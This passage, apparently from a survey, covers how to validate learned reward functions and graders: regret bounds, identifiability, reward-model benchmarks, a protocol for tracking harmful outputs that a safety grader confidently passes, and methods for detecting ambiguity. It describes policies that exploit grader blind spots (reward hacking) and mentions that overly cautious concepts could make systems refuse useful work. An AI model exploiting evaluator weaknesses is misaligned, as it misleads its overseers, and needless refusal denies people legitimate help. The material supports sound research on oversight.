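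Lukas Fluri, Leon Lang and colleagues (2024) prove a general result of this kind in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. They measure training error as the average difference between the learned and the true reward over the data, as a fraction of the true reward's range. They then study how much regret a policy that is optimal for the learned reward can have. When the data cover everything that can happen, a small enough error guarantees low regret, but how small it must be depends on how thinly the data cover the worst behaviour. For any fixed error above zero, some data distributions allow both an error of that size and high regret.

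Let ε be the permitted error, and take a bad policy whose behaviour makes up less than ε of the data. A reward function that gives this behaviour the top score and is right about everything else has an average error below ε, yet no policy scores higher than the bad one. Collecting better data doesn't always help. If an environment allows more than 1/ε bad policies that have no behaviour in common, the behaviour of at least one of them must make up less than ε of any dataset. With ε at 0.1%, 1,001 such policies are enough, and a language model can give far more different bad answers than that to one question.

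This worst-case result shows that a harmful reward function can fit the data, but not how often training would produce one.

### What unlimited data would leave open

A specification that makes no errors on its data can still be wrong elsewhere. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out which reward functions a learner could not tell apart even with infinitely many examples. They call a reward function partially identifiable when the data narrow it down only to a group of possible functions.

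Their idealised setting has finitely many states and actions, the agent can see which state it is in, and the reward may depend on the current state, the action and the next state. They also assume the data come from exactly the process the learning method is designed for.

| Unlimited data of this kind | What the data still leave open |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations by a perfect expert | Any change that keeps the expert's choices optimal, with very loose limits on states the expert never visits |
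| Noisy comparisons of short stretches of behaviour | Rewards for transitions that cannot happen |
| Noisy comparisons of complete runs | Rewards for transitions no run can reach, and changes that alter every run's total by the same amount |
| Error-free comparisons of short stretches | The scale of the rewards and, in some environments, everything except their order and which of them are zero |

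Comparisons that contain mistakes carry more information than comparisons without any. Suppose annotators compare three outcomes whose true rewards are either 1, 2 and 2.5 or 1, 2 and 10. Annotators who never make mistakes rank the outcomes the same way in both cases. If their mistakes follow the Bradley–Terry formula, they prefer the third outcome to the second about 62% of the time in the first case and 99.97% of the time in the second, so we can infer the size of the gap from how often they make mistakes. The size matters when a choice involves risk. In the first case, an even chance of the first or third outcome is worth 1.75 on average, which is less than the 2 from choosing the second outcome. In the second case, the same gamble is worth 5.5, which is more.

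This advantage relies on annotators making mistakes at exactly the rates the formula gives. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that real people don't follow the formula exactly and that real datasets are finite.

Much of the ambiguity is harmless. If every reward function that fits the data leads to the same behaviour, it doesn't matter which one the system learned. Skalse and colleagues show that this holds for most of the data sources they study, as long as the system looks for an optimal policy in the environment where it learned the reward. The notable exception is error-free comparisons.

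A learned reward function that fits an expert's behavior in training can still be wrong when the environment changes. Suppose that in training, telling a joke makes people smile with pleasure half the time and out of politeness the other half. The intended reward function gives 1 for pleasure and 0 for politeness, and a rival gives the reverse. Telling the joke is worth 0.5 on average under both, so an expert would act the same way under either, and demonstrations could not distinguish them. Among people who only smile politely, the joke is worth 0 under the intended reward and 1 under its rival. Skalse and colleagues prove that for every action whose consequences have changed, the average reward the learned function assigns could be any number.

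The proof covers demonstrations and other data that reveal only the expected value of actions, and it applies only when rewards depend on what happens next. Comparisons of short stretches of behavior avoid this particular problem, but they don't constrain the reward for transitions that were impossible in training. If nobody could build smiling mannequins during training, the reward for building them is still undetermined.

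### How reward model benchmarks work

To compare reward models without training a policy on each one, most developers use a benchmark of accepted cases. *RewardBench* (2024) established the usual format, in which each case has a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. Its cases cover chat, reasoning and safety. A reward model passes a case if it scores the chosen response higher, which random guessing would do 50% of the time.

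*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder version of the original benchmark for reward models. It has 1,865 cases in six areas: factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several right answers. About 70% of the prompts are previously unused questions from people talking to AI systems, which reduces the risk that reward models were trained on them. Most cases pair one good response with three bad ones, so a random guess would be right 25% of the time. Reward models scored about 20 points lower on average than on the original benchmark. The best model in the main comparison scored 84.1 overall, but only 66.3 on precise instructions such as answering without the letter "u".

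The benchmark's 102 Ties cases each have several right answers, so they can test how a reward model scores right answers relative to each other, which a single pair of one right and one wrong answer cannot. In one case, the prompt is to name a colour of the rainbow. A good reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one and give the right answers similar scores. Suppose it gives "red" 5.0, "green" 4.6 and "brown" 3.0. The right answers differ by 0.4, and the lower of them beats the wrong one by 1.6, so the model does well. If it gave "red" 8.0 instead, the right answers would differ by 3.4, which is more than the gap between "green" and "brown". Training on those scores would put more pressure on a policy to say "red" than to be correct.

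Yue, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rubrics*, have since raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score on the benchmark from 68.3 to 86.8, averaged over the five areas other than Ties, without training the model. They developed written guidance from 100 cases in each area, added it to the prompt and tested on the remaining cases. The safety score rose from 68.0 to 96.4. The guidance also helped with choosing among sampled answers, so it taught the model something useful. Still, a 28-point gain from written guidance suggests that part of the score reflects whether a grader knows what the benchmark's makers count as a good response.

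Some of the labels that tests treat as correct also come from other models. For factual accuracy, Malik and colleagues accepted a label when two language models independently agreed on it, then checked a sample by hand. A reward model that shared a false belief with both language models would be marked correct for it.

A more basic limitation is that none of the benchmark's responses came from a policy trained to raise the score of the reward model under test. Malik and colleagues collected responses from 20 existing models, some of which they prompted to make mistakes, and added some written by people. As in the smiling example, the benchmark covers ordinary situations and some deliberately awkward ones, but nobody has searched for this particular reward model's equivalent of the wired faces.

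### Does accuracy predict the result of training?

The answer depends on how developers use the reward model. Malik and colleagues first tried best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes several answers and the reward model picks one. They had 113 reward models each choose among 16 answers to questions from seven standard tests. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the chosen answers. (A Pearson correlation is 1 when two quantities rise together in a straight line and 0 when they have no linear relation.)

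Malik and colleagues then trained policies against 17 reward models with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method that repeatedly generates responses, scores them and adjusts the policy. Benchmark scores predicted the quality of the resulting policies poorly. They roughly identified the weakest reward models, but models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies. Some of the top scorers hardly improved the policy because they were built from a different base model than the policy was. The researchers conclude that good accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for this kind of training.

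Best-of-16 only picks from answers the model would have given anyway, while PPO can train the model to give answers it would almost never have given. The pattern therefore fits the smiling example, in which a search over 16 situations seldom goes wrong. This isn't proof, because the tests measure skills such as mathematics and coding, and the policies may have levelled off because the base model could not do much better.

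*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) used people's votes to measure the outcome of training with nine popular reward models that did well on RewardBench. Each reward model scored 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and its scores determined which answers a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained to prefer. The training method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses a fixed set of answer pairs and generates no new responses during training. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous models, then cast 12,190 votes on the resulting models.

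The untrained model scored 1178. The best of the nine trained models reached 1216, but four scored between 1172 and 1176. Those four differences are small enough to be noise, so training on four well-regarded reward models seems to have made no difference that voters noticed. Across the nine, reward models with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce trained models that scored worse.

Frick and colleagues built a benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), from 16,038 human votes and a set of questions with checkable answers. Its best measures correlated at 0.77 with the voting results. Accuracy on individual human votes was the best predictor, and the correlation rose to 0.80 when they judged each reward model mainly by its weakest categories instead of its average. They suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one area, as we would expect from the argument about regret.

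There are several reasons to be cautious about these correlations. With nine models, the usual 95% interval around 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95, and Frick and colleagues picked the best measures after comparing many. They also point out that DPO may exploit a reward model less than PPO does. Finally, their standard is what visitors to a website prefer, which may differ from what a designer means by "honest" or "helpful".

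*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) describes a synthetic experiment that uses a stand-in for the true reward, so that regret can be measured directly. Accuracy on RewardBench correlated only weakly with policy regret. The paper attributes this to overoptimisation, in which a policy keeps raising the learned score after the true quality has stopped improving.

### Testing a grader by training against it

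A developer can also test a specification by training a policy against it and examining the policy's outputs. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon et al., 2026) proposes a protocol for doing this with graders that return a probability. Its main example is Jev, a commercial grader that estimates how likely a response is to be harmful.

In normal use, a team accepts Jev's confident verdicts and sends the uncertain ones to a stronger model. A harmful response that Jev confidently passes gets no second look, and Lee and colleagues call this a confident miss. They worry that training will teach a policy to produce more of them. The protocol has four stages:

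1. Before training, the team fixes the wording of its question to the grader. It then chooses the lowest confidence threshold at which the confident verdicts are at least 95% accurate on 100 labelled responses. For Jev this was 0.93.
2. The team compares the grader's verdicts with human labels on existing responses, to see which way the errors run.
3. It trains a policy against the grader and tracks how often the policy produces confident misses. A clear fall is a pass and a clear rise is a failure. Anything else goes to people to decide.
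4. Human annotators check a sample of responses from the end of training.

In the second stage, Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful responses (11.2%) and never confidently rejected a harmless one. Its confident errors were therefore all approvals of harmful responses, which an optimiser could exploit.

For the third stage, Lee and colleagues trained two language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, using one minus Jev's probability of harm as the reward for responses to harmful requests. Two other graders, not used in the reward, counted the harm. According to the main one, confident misses became rarer in all 11 runs, clearly in seven. In one main run, they fell from 1.48% to 0.54% of responses to harmful requests. But they made up a growing share of the remaining harm in most comparisons, because training removed the harm Jev detected faster than the harm it missed. Someone who looked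 only at that share would have concluded that the policy was learning to evade Jev.

The result changed when Lee and colleagues rounded Jev's output, so that a response earned 1 if its probability of harm was below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. Confident misses then rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points in their two runs. The rounded and unrounded rewards classify every response the same way at a cut-off of 0.5, so no accuracy test at that cut-off could have distinguished them. HarmBench, a standard safety benchmark, would not have revealed the problem either, since the success rate of its attacks fell from 28.7% to about 16.5%.

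The rounded reward may be worse because it provides so little training signal. The training method compares eight responses to the same prompt and learns nothing if all eight earn the same reward. For harmful requests, this happened in 92% of groups with the rounded reward, compared with 70–75% when the reward was the probability. The few remaining groups with the rounded reward produced much larger updates.

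The human check in the fourth stage found problems with the graders used to count confident misses, the harmful responses that Jev had confidently passed. Two annotators labelled 200 responses from two of the runs. In their final labels, only 13.3% of the responses that Jev had confidently passed and the main reference grader had flagged were harmful, so the reference grader had greatly overstated the number of confident misses. The annotators also often disagreed with each other, scoring 0.21 on an agreement scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They identified ten confident misses. GPT-4o mini, the stronger model meant to back Jev up, caught none of them, and the much newer GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 caught one.

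Lee and colleagues fixed only the threshold rule in advance and derived the other criteria from the same experiments, so the protocol still needs to be tested on a grader that wasn't used to design it. The protocol also tests only for harm. The Llama policies trained on Jev's probability became less helpful, losing to the original model in head-to-head comparisons at every checkpoint, until Lee and colleagues added a helpfulness term to the reward. A policy could therefore pass all four stages while getting worse at something the reward left out.

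Robot experiments have shown a similar mix of improvement and exploitation. Liang and colleagues cite a study called CriticHack, in which training a robot's policy against a fixed learned reward could make the policy succeed more often but also pick the wrong object more often, and an overall success rate would show only the improvement.

### Would weaker optimisation and repeated audits be enough?

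A system doesn't have to search for the highest score, and a flawed specification may do less harm when the system searches less hard. Soares describes systems that don't push so hard in any direction as a promising line of research. In the smiling example, a system that considers 16 situations chooses a wired face only 1.6% of the time, and Jev's unrounded reward did not visibly reduce safety over 300 training steps. Liang and colleagues argue that the accuracy a reward model needs depends on the decision it is used for. Their best robotic reward models ranked finished attempts well enough to select the good ones, even though the models' scores during an attempt were unreliable.

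This is a good reply for a chatbot that picks among a few drafts, but it is weaker for a system that makes many decisions, since a 1.6% rate means about 16 wired faces in every 1,000 choices. A small search is not always safe either. Frick and colleagues had reward models choose among up to 32 programs, and many of the models were more likely to choose a wrong program when they had more to choose from.

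The usual limit on optimisation, the penalty for moving away from a reference model, measures distance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the reference model produces wrongly scored responses with probability q, a policy can produce nothing else at a distance of only

ln(1/q)

For an error rate of q = 0.001, the distance at which every response could be an error is about 6.9. For an error rate of one in a million, it is about 13.8, so making the specification a thousand times more accurate only doubles this distance. Fluri, Lang and colleagues also prove that their problem persists under penalties of this kind. A strong enough penalty would still prevent the problem, but also most of the improvement that training was meant to bring.

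Repeated auditing has an advantage over a fixed test because the auditors sample responses that the optimised policy actually produces. If they find no errors in 200 random responses, they can be 95% confident that the policy's own error rate is below about 1.5%. They can also label any errors they find and retrain the reward model on them.

The bound no longer holds after the next round of training, because the policy then behaves differently. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) partly addresses this by giving more weight to existing comparisons that resemble the current policy's outputs. This makes better use of old labels but cannot supply labels for kinds of responses that nobody has compared. A bound of 1.5% is also far too high for an irreversible mistake. Lowering it to one in 10,000 would again take about 30,000 clean cases,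 this time after every update.

Few companies could pay people to do that, so graders will do most of it, and Lee and colleagues' results suggest that graders tend to miss the same things. Two open safety classifiers each missed about half of the 30 harmful responses that Jev had confidently passed. If their errors had been independent of Jev's, each would have missed about three. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that when a system generates its own tasks and rewards, the policy and its evaluators may adapt to one another while performance by any independent standard stays flat or declines.

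Audits also depend on the auditors recognising errors. They would immediately spot a face wired into a smile. They would have much more trouble with a case Hibbard later worried about, in which a machine alters a person to be content with very little, because she would tell them that she was happy.

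## How can the deciding cases be found?

A test case is informative when specifications that fit all the data so far give different results for it. If they all give the same result, labelling the case rules none of them out.

Suppose a team's accepted cases are consistent with 16 rules that its happiness grader might have learned. A new case that eight rules classify as "happy" and eight as "not happy" eliminates half of them, whichever verdict the team accepts. Three more cases that each split the remaining rules evenly would leave only one.

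A single description of a wired face would have exposed the problem in the smiling example, but the team has to think of that case or have a method for finding it. Random testing is much slower and can easily miss cases this rare.

### Getting a system to notice an ambiguity

An inductive ambiguity arises when the training data don't settle how a concept applies to new cases. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, describe the problem of training a system to detect these ambiguities and consult a person about them. In their version of the tank story, all the photographs of Soviet tanks were taken on sunny days and all those of American tanks on cloudy days. They want a classifier that can detect that it has no examples of Soviet tanks on cloudy days and request clarification. It should do this only when necessary, because referring every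 case to a person would save no work.

Bayesian methods seem well suited to finding these cases. A Bayesian classifier assigns a probability to each possible rule and updates these probabilities as data come in. If it has a variable for how much brightness matters, and the data don't determine its value, the classifier will be uncertain how to classify an American tank in sunshine. Taylor and colleagues point out that the hard part is having the right variables. A classifier that can't represent whether a smiling object is conscious can't be uncertain about whether consciousness matters.

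The starting probabilities also matter, because Bayesian updating leaves the relative odds of two rules unchanged when they fit the data equally well, however much data there is. Suppose a classifier starts with odds of 99 to 1 in favour of "she smiles" over "she feels good about her life", because the first rule is simpler. After a million cases in which the rules agree, it will still assign a 99% probability to the grieving host being happy, so the estimated benefit of requesting a label will be small. Standard neural networks are worse, since they don't track rival rules by default and are often overconfident.

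**Active learning** looks directly for cases where candidate rules disagree. The learner keeps a set of rules that have done well so far and requests labels that would eliminate some of them. In the tank example, it might pick a picture of an American tank on a sunny day. Labeling that picture "American" would eliminate the brightness rule.

Most guarantees for active learning assume either a very simple set of rules or that future cases will resemble the training cases. In an example from Taylor and colleagues, the second assumption fails because the Soviets learn about a tank classifier and disguise their tanks as American ones. A reward model has a similar problem during training because the policy keeps producing new kinds of responses.

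An active learner can also ask about the boundary of the wrong concept, which only makes that concept more precise. Arbital, a website of explanatory articles on AI alignment, describes a hypothetical learner that already identifies tanks by brightness. The cases it finds borderline are random patterns of medium brightness. The user doesn't know what these are for and labels them all "not a tank", so the learner concludes that only very bright images are tanks.

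Arbital suggests looking for a different concept by blocking the one the system has already learned and seeing whether it can learn another from the same data. It also suggests generating random examples of the learned concept and checking whether a second model can tell them apart from the real positive examples. If a system trained to recognize tanks had learned only brightness, this second check would show that brightness leaves something out, because random bright images look nothing like photographs of tanks.

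In a comment on the article, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argues that a moderately sophisticated reasoner could work out what was going on because it could predict what a person would say about two proposed classifications. He therefore thinks the problem is more about motivation than ability. This argument is more convincing for today's language models than it was for image classifiers. But a reward model only outputs a score, so even if it contains the relevant knowledge, it can't output a question about which classification is intended.

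**Conformal prediction** returns a set of possible verdicts for each case instead of a single one. In a common version, the developer holds back some labelled cases and measures how unusual each one is for its label. For a new case, the set includes every verdict except those that would make the case look more unusual than about 95% of the held-back cases. The set contains the right verdict about 95% of the time, and a set with two verdicts suggests that the case is ambiguous.

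This guarantee requires the old and new cases to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Taylor and colleagues note that this is only slightly weaker than assuming all the cases come independently from one distribution. They also consider 95% far too low when one error could be highly undesirable. For example, the wired faces are so rare that a predictor could confidently label every one of them "happy" and still be right 99.9% of the time, yet they are the cases an optimiser would choose.

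KWIK learning, short for "knows what it knows", comes closest to the guarantee designers want. The learner gives a verdict only when all its plausible rules agree, and otherwise passes the case to a person. Suppose it starts with N rules, one of which is correct, and the person makes no labeling mistakes. Each question then eliminates at least one rule, so the learner asks at most N − 1 questions and never gives a wrong verdict. This holds even if an adversary chooses the cases.

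Efficient KWIK algorithms exist only for simple sets of rules, such as small finite sets or weighted sums of a few features. The guarantee also depends on one of the rules being right. If every rule in the set equates smiling with happiness, they will all classify the mannequins the same way, so the learner will not request a label. A variant of KWIK relaxes this assumption, but the number of labels it needs can grow exponentially with the number of features. If the number doubled with each feature, 20 features would require about a million labels.

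### Which question should come first?

Even a system that finds real ambiguities may ask about them in an unhelpful order. Soares imagines one that spends its first week asking about wind patterns and its second asking about differences in elevation. By the time it asks whether brains are necessary, the programmers have lost interest. It may not be obvious to the system, as it is to people, that whether a human-shaped thing has a brain matters more than whether it is standing on a mountain. Soares thinks there might be a compact criterion for finding the most likely or most surprising ambiguities, but leaves the search for one as an open problem.

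Questions can be ranked by how much their answers would improve the system's choice of plan. This works better than counting the rules each answer eliminates, because a question about wind could eliminate as many rules as a question about brains. Suppose a plan to build mannequins scores 10 if brains don't matter and 0 if they do, while a plan to help people scores 9 either way. If the system assigns a 5% chance to brains mattering, the mannequin plan has an expected score of 9.5, so the system would choose it. Asking about brains first would raise the expected score to 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 9 = 9.95, a gain of 0.45 points. Asking about wind would add nothing if neither plan's score depends on it.

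This still relies on the system's own probabilities. If it assigned only a 0.1% chance to brains mattering, the answer would be worth 0.009 points, and the system might skip the question to save an annotator's time. The regret from getting it wrong would still be 9 points. Designers could rank questions by the largest possible regret instead, but then any far-fetched question with high enough stakes would go to the top of the list.

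Language models are a more practical way to choose questions. They have learned from a great deal of text about what people care about, so it is reasonable to expect them to treat brains as more important than wind. A team could give a model two interpretations of a clause and ask for a realistic situation where they lead to different verdicts. Xie and colleagues did something similar to find conflicts in OpenAI's Model Spec, and people had to check only 13 candidates by hand.

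The main risk is that the model proposing the questions will miss the same problems as the grader. Lee and colleagues found that different graders tended to miss the same harmful responses, and a model that detects nothing unusual in a response is unlikely to propose a question about it. Asking a question also helps only where people agree on the answer.

### Conservative concepts

A system could also avoid ambiguous cases instead of resolving them. Taylor and colleagues call a concept conservative if it excludes very atypical examples and edge cases. They imagine showing a system 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects, then telling it to make screwdrivers. The simplest rule that separates the two groups may also cover extremely tiny screwdrivers, which are cheaper and easier to make. With a conservative concept, the system would make a fairly average screwdriver.

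The concept can also be too narrow. The narrowest concept that fits the data covers only the 10,000 screwdrivers in the training set. Since the system can't reproduce any of these exactly, it would report that it cannot make a screwdriver.

Finding something in between is difficult. A system that produces whatever its classifier is most confident about tends to produce strange edge cases. Training it to make objects that a second model can't distinguish from real examples may demand too much, because spotting a difference is often easier than removing it. For instance, the system may not have the exact shades of paint used on the original screwdrivers. Taylor and colleagues also suggest counting only unambiguously positive cases, which would make conservative concepts depend on the ambiguity detection described above. They aren't sure that "conservative concept" corresponds to a single natural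 idea.

A conservative concept of happiness would have the advantage of excluding the mannequins and the wired faces without anyone having to think of them beforehand. But it might also exclude the contented man who never smiles, or a way of living well that is missing from the training data. A system guided by it would favour ordinary lives over unusual good ones.

For prohibitions, a narrow concept is less cautious. A narrow concept of harm would exclude unusual harms, which designers are most likely to have overlooked. To be cautious about harm, a team needs a narrow concept of "harmless" instead, but a system limited to typically harmless actions may refuse much useful work.

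### A driving test for values

Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, study how short a test can be if the tester chooses the questions well. They compare such a test to a driving test, since the same few questions should work for any robot. They count a robot as exactly aligned if its behaviour is optimal under a person's reward function, with zero regret from every starting state.

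Their main method assumes that the reward is linear in its features, which means it is a weighted sum of measurable quantities. If φ(s) lists the features of a situation s and w lists their weights, the reward is

R(s) = w · φ(s)

The tester builds the test as follows:

1. Find the best actions in every state under the person's own weights.
2. Compare each best action with each worse action in the same state, and calculate how the expected totals of the features would differ, counting later amounts for less.
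3. Turn each difference into a constraint. If Φ stands for the totals, the robot's weights w′ must satisfy w′ · (Φ(best) − Φ(worse)) > 0.
4. Remove every constraint that the others already imply, using linear programming.
5. Check the robot's weights against the constraints that remain.

If the tester can't see the robot's weights, she can ask it to choose between complete courses of action. If the robot prefers A to B, that gives a constraint of the same kind, w′ · (Φ(A) − Φ(B)) > 0. Each constraint limits the weights to a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary.

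To see how this works with two features, take a delivery robot whose reward is w₁ times the number of parcels it delivers plus w₂ times the number of pedestrians it startles. Its designers accept four preferences:

| Preferred outcome | Rejected outcome | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| 1 parcel, nobody startled | No parcels, nobody startled | w₁ > 0 |
| No parcels, nobody startled | No parcels, 1 person startled | −w₂ > 0 |
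| No parcels, nobody startled | 1 parcel, 1 person startled | −w₁ − w₂ > 0 |
| 10 parcels, 1 person startled | No parcels, nobody startled | 10w₁ + w₂ > 0 |

Adding the last two constraints gives 9w₁ > 0, so w₁ must be positive and the first question is unnecessary. The third constraint says that w₂ is less than −w₁, so w₂ must be negative and the second question is unnecessary too. The constraints from the remaining two questions form a wedge on a graph of w₁ against w₂, containing every pair of weights for which startling someone is worse than losing one parcel but not as bad as losing ten.

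A robot with weights 1 and −0.5 fails because it would startle someone to deliver a single parcel. One with weights 1 and −20 fails because it would give up ten parcels to avoid startling one person. A robot with weights 1 and −9 passes. But if the designers' weights are 1 and −4, they would startle one person to deliver six parcels (6 − 4 = 2), while this robot would refuse (6 − 9 = −3). The test is exact only if no such choice can arise on the robot's route. If it can, the procedure adds the constraint 6w₁ + w₂ > 0, which makes the ten-parcel question redundant.

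The inequalities have to be strict, because a robot with both weights at zero would pass a test that allowed ties. That robot would be indifferent between all outcomes, so any behaviour would be optimal for it, including behaviour the designers would hate.

The guarantee requires a robot that acts optimally for some reward function and shares the person's features. Brown and colleagues call the shared linear features their biggest assumption, but argue that the features can be arbitrarily complex and can even come from a neural network whose last layer takes a weighted sum. Reward models for language models usually have this form. But these models typically have thousands of internal features, and nobody knows how to express the intended concept of honesty as a weighting of them.

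The assumption of optimal behaviour matters just as much. Without it, no finite number of observed actions can prove exact alignment, because a robot that acts at random might choose correctly every time. With two possible actions in each of ten states, it would do so about once in 1,000 attempts.

### How well did the short tests work?

Brown and colleagues first tried their tests in small grid worlds. In one, the robot had to reach a goal on an island without entering the water. Two preference questions were enough to verify any robot that met the assumptions. One checked that the robot would go to the goal instead of wandering over more land, and the other checked that it preferred land to water. In a range of random grids, tests using the robot's weights or preferences were always accurate.

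Tests based only on the robot's actions were less reliable. One method was to ask for the robot's action in every state where the choice mattered a lot. This took many more questions than the alternatives, because different states often mattered for the same reason.

In a driving simulation, the researchers then had to infer the tester's values from her preferences. When a computer program with a known reward function provided the preferences, the best tests classified every robot correctly. One of these tests used only six of the 100 preferences collected. A pilot study that used real people's preferences produced a test that was 72% accurate.

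That drop is the most important result for validation. The computer program had a linear reward function and applied it consistently, whereas people may care about features that aren't in the formula and may answer inconsistently. A pilot study can't show how much each contributed, but it suggests that the short tests depend heavily on the idealised tester.

Brown and colleagues also prove a result that doesn't need linear rewards and covers every environment with the same states and reward function. It assumes that the tester can build any environment she likes. She rescales the rewards so that the best state is worth 1 and the worst 0. If a state should be worth 0.6, with an allowed error of 0.05, she builds two environments where the robot can either stay in that state or take a gamble that leads to the best state or the worst. In the first, the chance of the best state is 55%, and the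 robot should stay. In the second, the chance is 65%, and it should gamble. A robot that does both must value the state at between 0.55 and 0.65.

Two environments are enough because the tester sets up a gamble of this kind for every state at once. But counting this as two questions is a little misleading, because each requires the robot's choice in every state. With a million states, the tester would have to check about two million choices. She would also need to know the correct value of each state, which designers usually don't know for a concept such as well-being.

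### Asking for an explanation instead of a verdict

A team that can't think of the deciding case may still find the error by asking why the specification produced its output on a familiar case. *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2023) develops this idea into a framework called REVEALE.

In their example, a self-driving car learns from journeys in which drivers stop for people walking dogs. The data include no dogs on their own. The car could have learned to stop for pedestrians only, for pedestrians with dogs, for pedestrians or dogs, or for any object, including a plastic bag. The designers intend it to stop for pedestrians or dogs. A car that has learned to stop only for pedestrians with dogs will behave correctly in every situation in the data but might hit a stray dog.

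REVEALE first calculates which reward functions are probable given a set of ranked journeys. It then takes the most probable one and shows the tester its reward for a familiar situation, such as a person with a dog, along with how much each feature contributed. If the dog contributed almost nothing, the tester can see that something is wrong without having thought of a stray dog. She then rejects the explanation, and REVEALE shows her one from another plausible reward function. Her choice between the two becomes new data, and the cycle repeats until the reward function passes every check.

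For a linear reward, one perfect explanation would settle everything, because the contributions reveal the weights. But a tester who could write that explanation would already know the reward function. Choosing between two explanations is more realistic. Mahmud and colleagues show that each choice halves the remaining possibilities on average, so ruling out x% of them takes

k = log₂(1 / (1 − x/100))

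choices. Ruling out 99% takes seven. This assumes that the explanations point in random directions, which they acknowledge may not hold in practice. In their experiments, accuracy levelled off only after 64 choices for linear rewards and 256 for non-linear ones.

They tested the framework in five simple simulated domains. In each, the training data either had features that always occurred together or left out an important feature. In WaterWorld, for example, the water was always in the same place during training, so a system could learn to avoid the place instead of the water. The table shows the average reward in new environments when the tester chose between explanations. Gradient explanations show the size and direction of each feature's effect, while saliency maps show only its size.

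| Domain | No explanations | Gradient explanations | Saliency maps | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaterWorld | −6.33 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| DogWalk | −4.19 | −2.01 | −15.6 | −2.00 |
| LavaLand | −7.72 | −2.50 | −5.50 | −2.50 |
| AVNav (route planning) | −6.20 | −4.41 | −4.51 | −3.58 |
| CoinRush | 0.00 | 29.11 | 28.57 | 29.34 |

Without explanations, accuracy stopped improving after 128 journeys for linear rewards and 1,024 for non-linear ones, because more journeys of the same kind contained nothing new about the situations that mattered.

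The DogWalk result shows that a poor explanation can be worse than none. A saliency map can show that dogs affect the reward without showing whether stopping for them raises or lowers it. A tester who approves such a map could therefore approve a car that does the opposite of what they want.

Mahmud and colleagues criticise Brown and colleagues' approach because it detects misalignment without correcting it and checks only situations that occur in training. The first criticism is fair. The second applies to the tests built for a single environment, but not to the result about two specially built environments. REVEALE is also limited, because it needs features that the tester can understand. "Dog" and "lava" are easy to judge, but a language model's internal features don't come with names.

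### Changing cases without changing the verdict

Working from the cases themselves is easier with language models. Rewriting an accepted, labelled case in different ways, without changing anything relevant, turns it into many tests. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to look for systematic weaknesses in reward models.

The Bradley–Terry formula converts the difference between a reward model's scores for two responses into the model's confidence that the better one is better. If translating the responses reduces the better one's lead in score from 2 to 1, confidence falls from about 0.88 to about 0.73. An ordinary accuracy test would miss this change because it would count the model as correct both times.

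For each type of rewriting, Zang and colleagues calculate the drop in confidence for every case. If the rewriting had no systematic effect, a drop would be as likely as a rise of the same size. They therefore flip the signs of the differences at random, many times over, and see how often chance alone produces a result as large as the real one. If B is the number of repetitions and c is how often this happens, the p-value is

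p = (c + 1) / (B + 1)

With 9,999 repetitions and nine results as large as the real one, p would be 0.001. They also report an effect size, the average drop divided by the standard deviation of the drops, because with enough cases even a trivial drop becomes statistically significant. They provide a correction for running many tests, too. Testing 26 models on ten types of rewriting takes 260 tests, and at a 5% threshold about 13 would look significant even if no model had any weakness.

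Five of the ten rewritings change the user's prompt, for example by adding typos or a meaningless web link. The other five change the responses, for example by replacing words with synonyms, adding detail or translating them. On the chat cases of RM-Bench, an existing benchmark, translation significantly reduced the confidence of 22 of the 26 reward models, and synonyms did so for 20. A meaningless link after the prompt affected 13 models, and extra spaces around punctuation affected only three. The models were much more stable on mathematics and code than on chat and safety.

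Zang and colleagues state that 21 of the 26 models failed on both kinds of rewriting, but their detailed results show a significant weakness on both kinds in 15 models and on at least one kind in 22. By either count, most of the models were sensitive to rewriting that should not have mattered. Zang and colleagues suggest that the reward models may rely more on surface wording than on meaning. That is plausible, though a synonym or a translation can also change the meaning slightly, which would justify some loss of confidence.

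Zang and colleagues also tested whether these weaknesses affect training. They took five reward models with low measured risk and five with high risk, and trained two policies with each, one on clean data and one on rewritten data. GPT-5 then compared the two policies' answers. The higher a reward model's measured risk, the worse the policy trained on rewritten data did relative to the one trained on clean data, with a rank correlation of −0.88. This is good evidence that the audit measures something that matters in training. The correlation is probably weaker across reward models in general, because they selected models from the two extremes and trained the policies on the same chat dataset they had used for the audit.

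The audit measures whether scores are stable, not whether they are correct. A reward model that gave every response the same score would have a confidence of 0.5 before and after any rewriting, and would pass. The audit also detects only the kinds of sensitivity that someone thought to test for. If a reward model overrated smiling mannequins in English and did so just as confidently in French, the audit would not detect the error.

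## What does inspecting the specification itself reveal?

A team can also examine a specification directly instead of sampling its outputs. It can measure how much two learned reward functions differ, look for the features that drive the scores, or turn preference data into principles that people can read.

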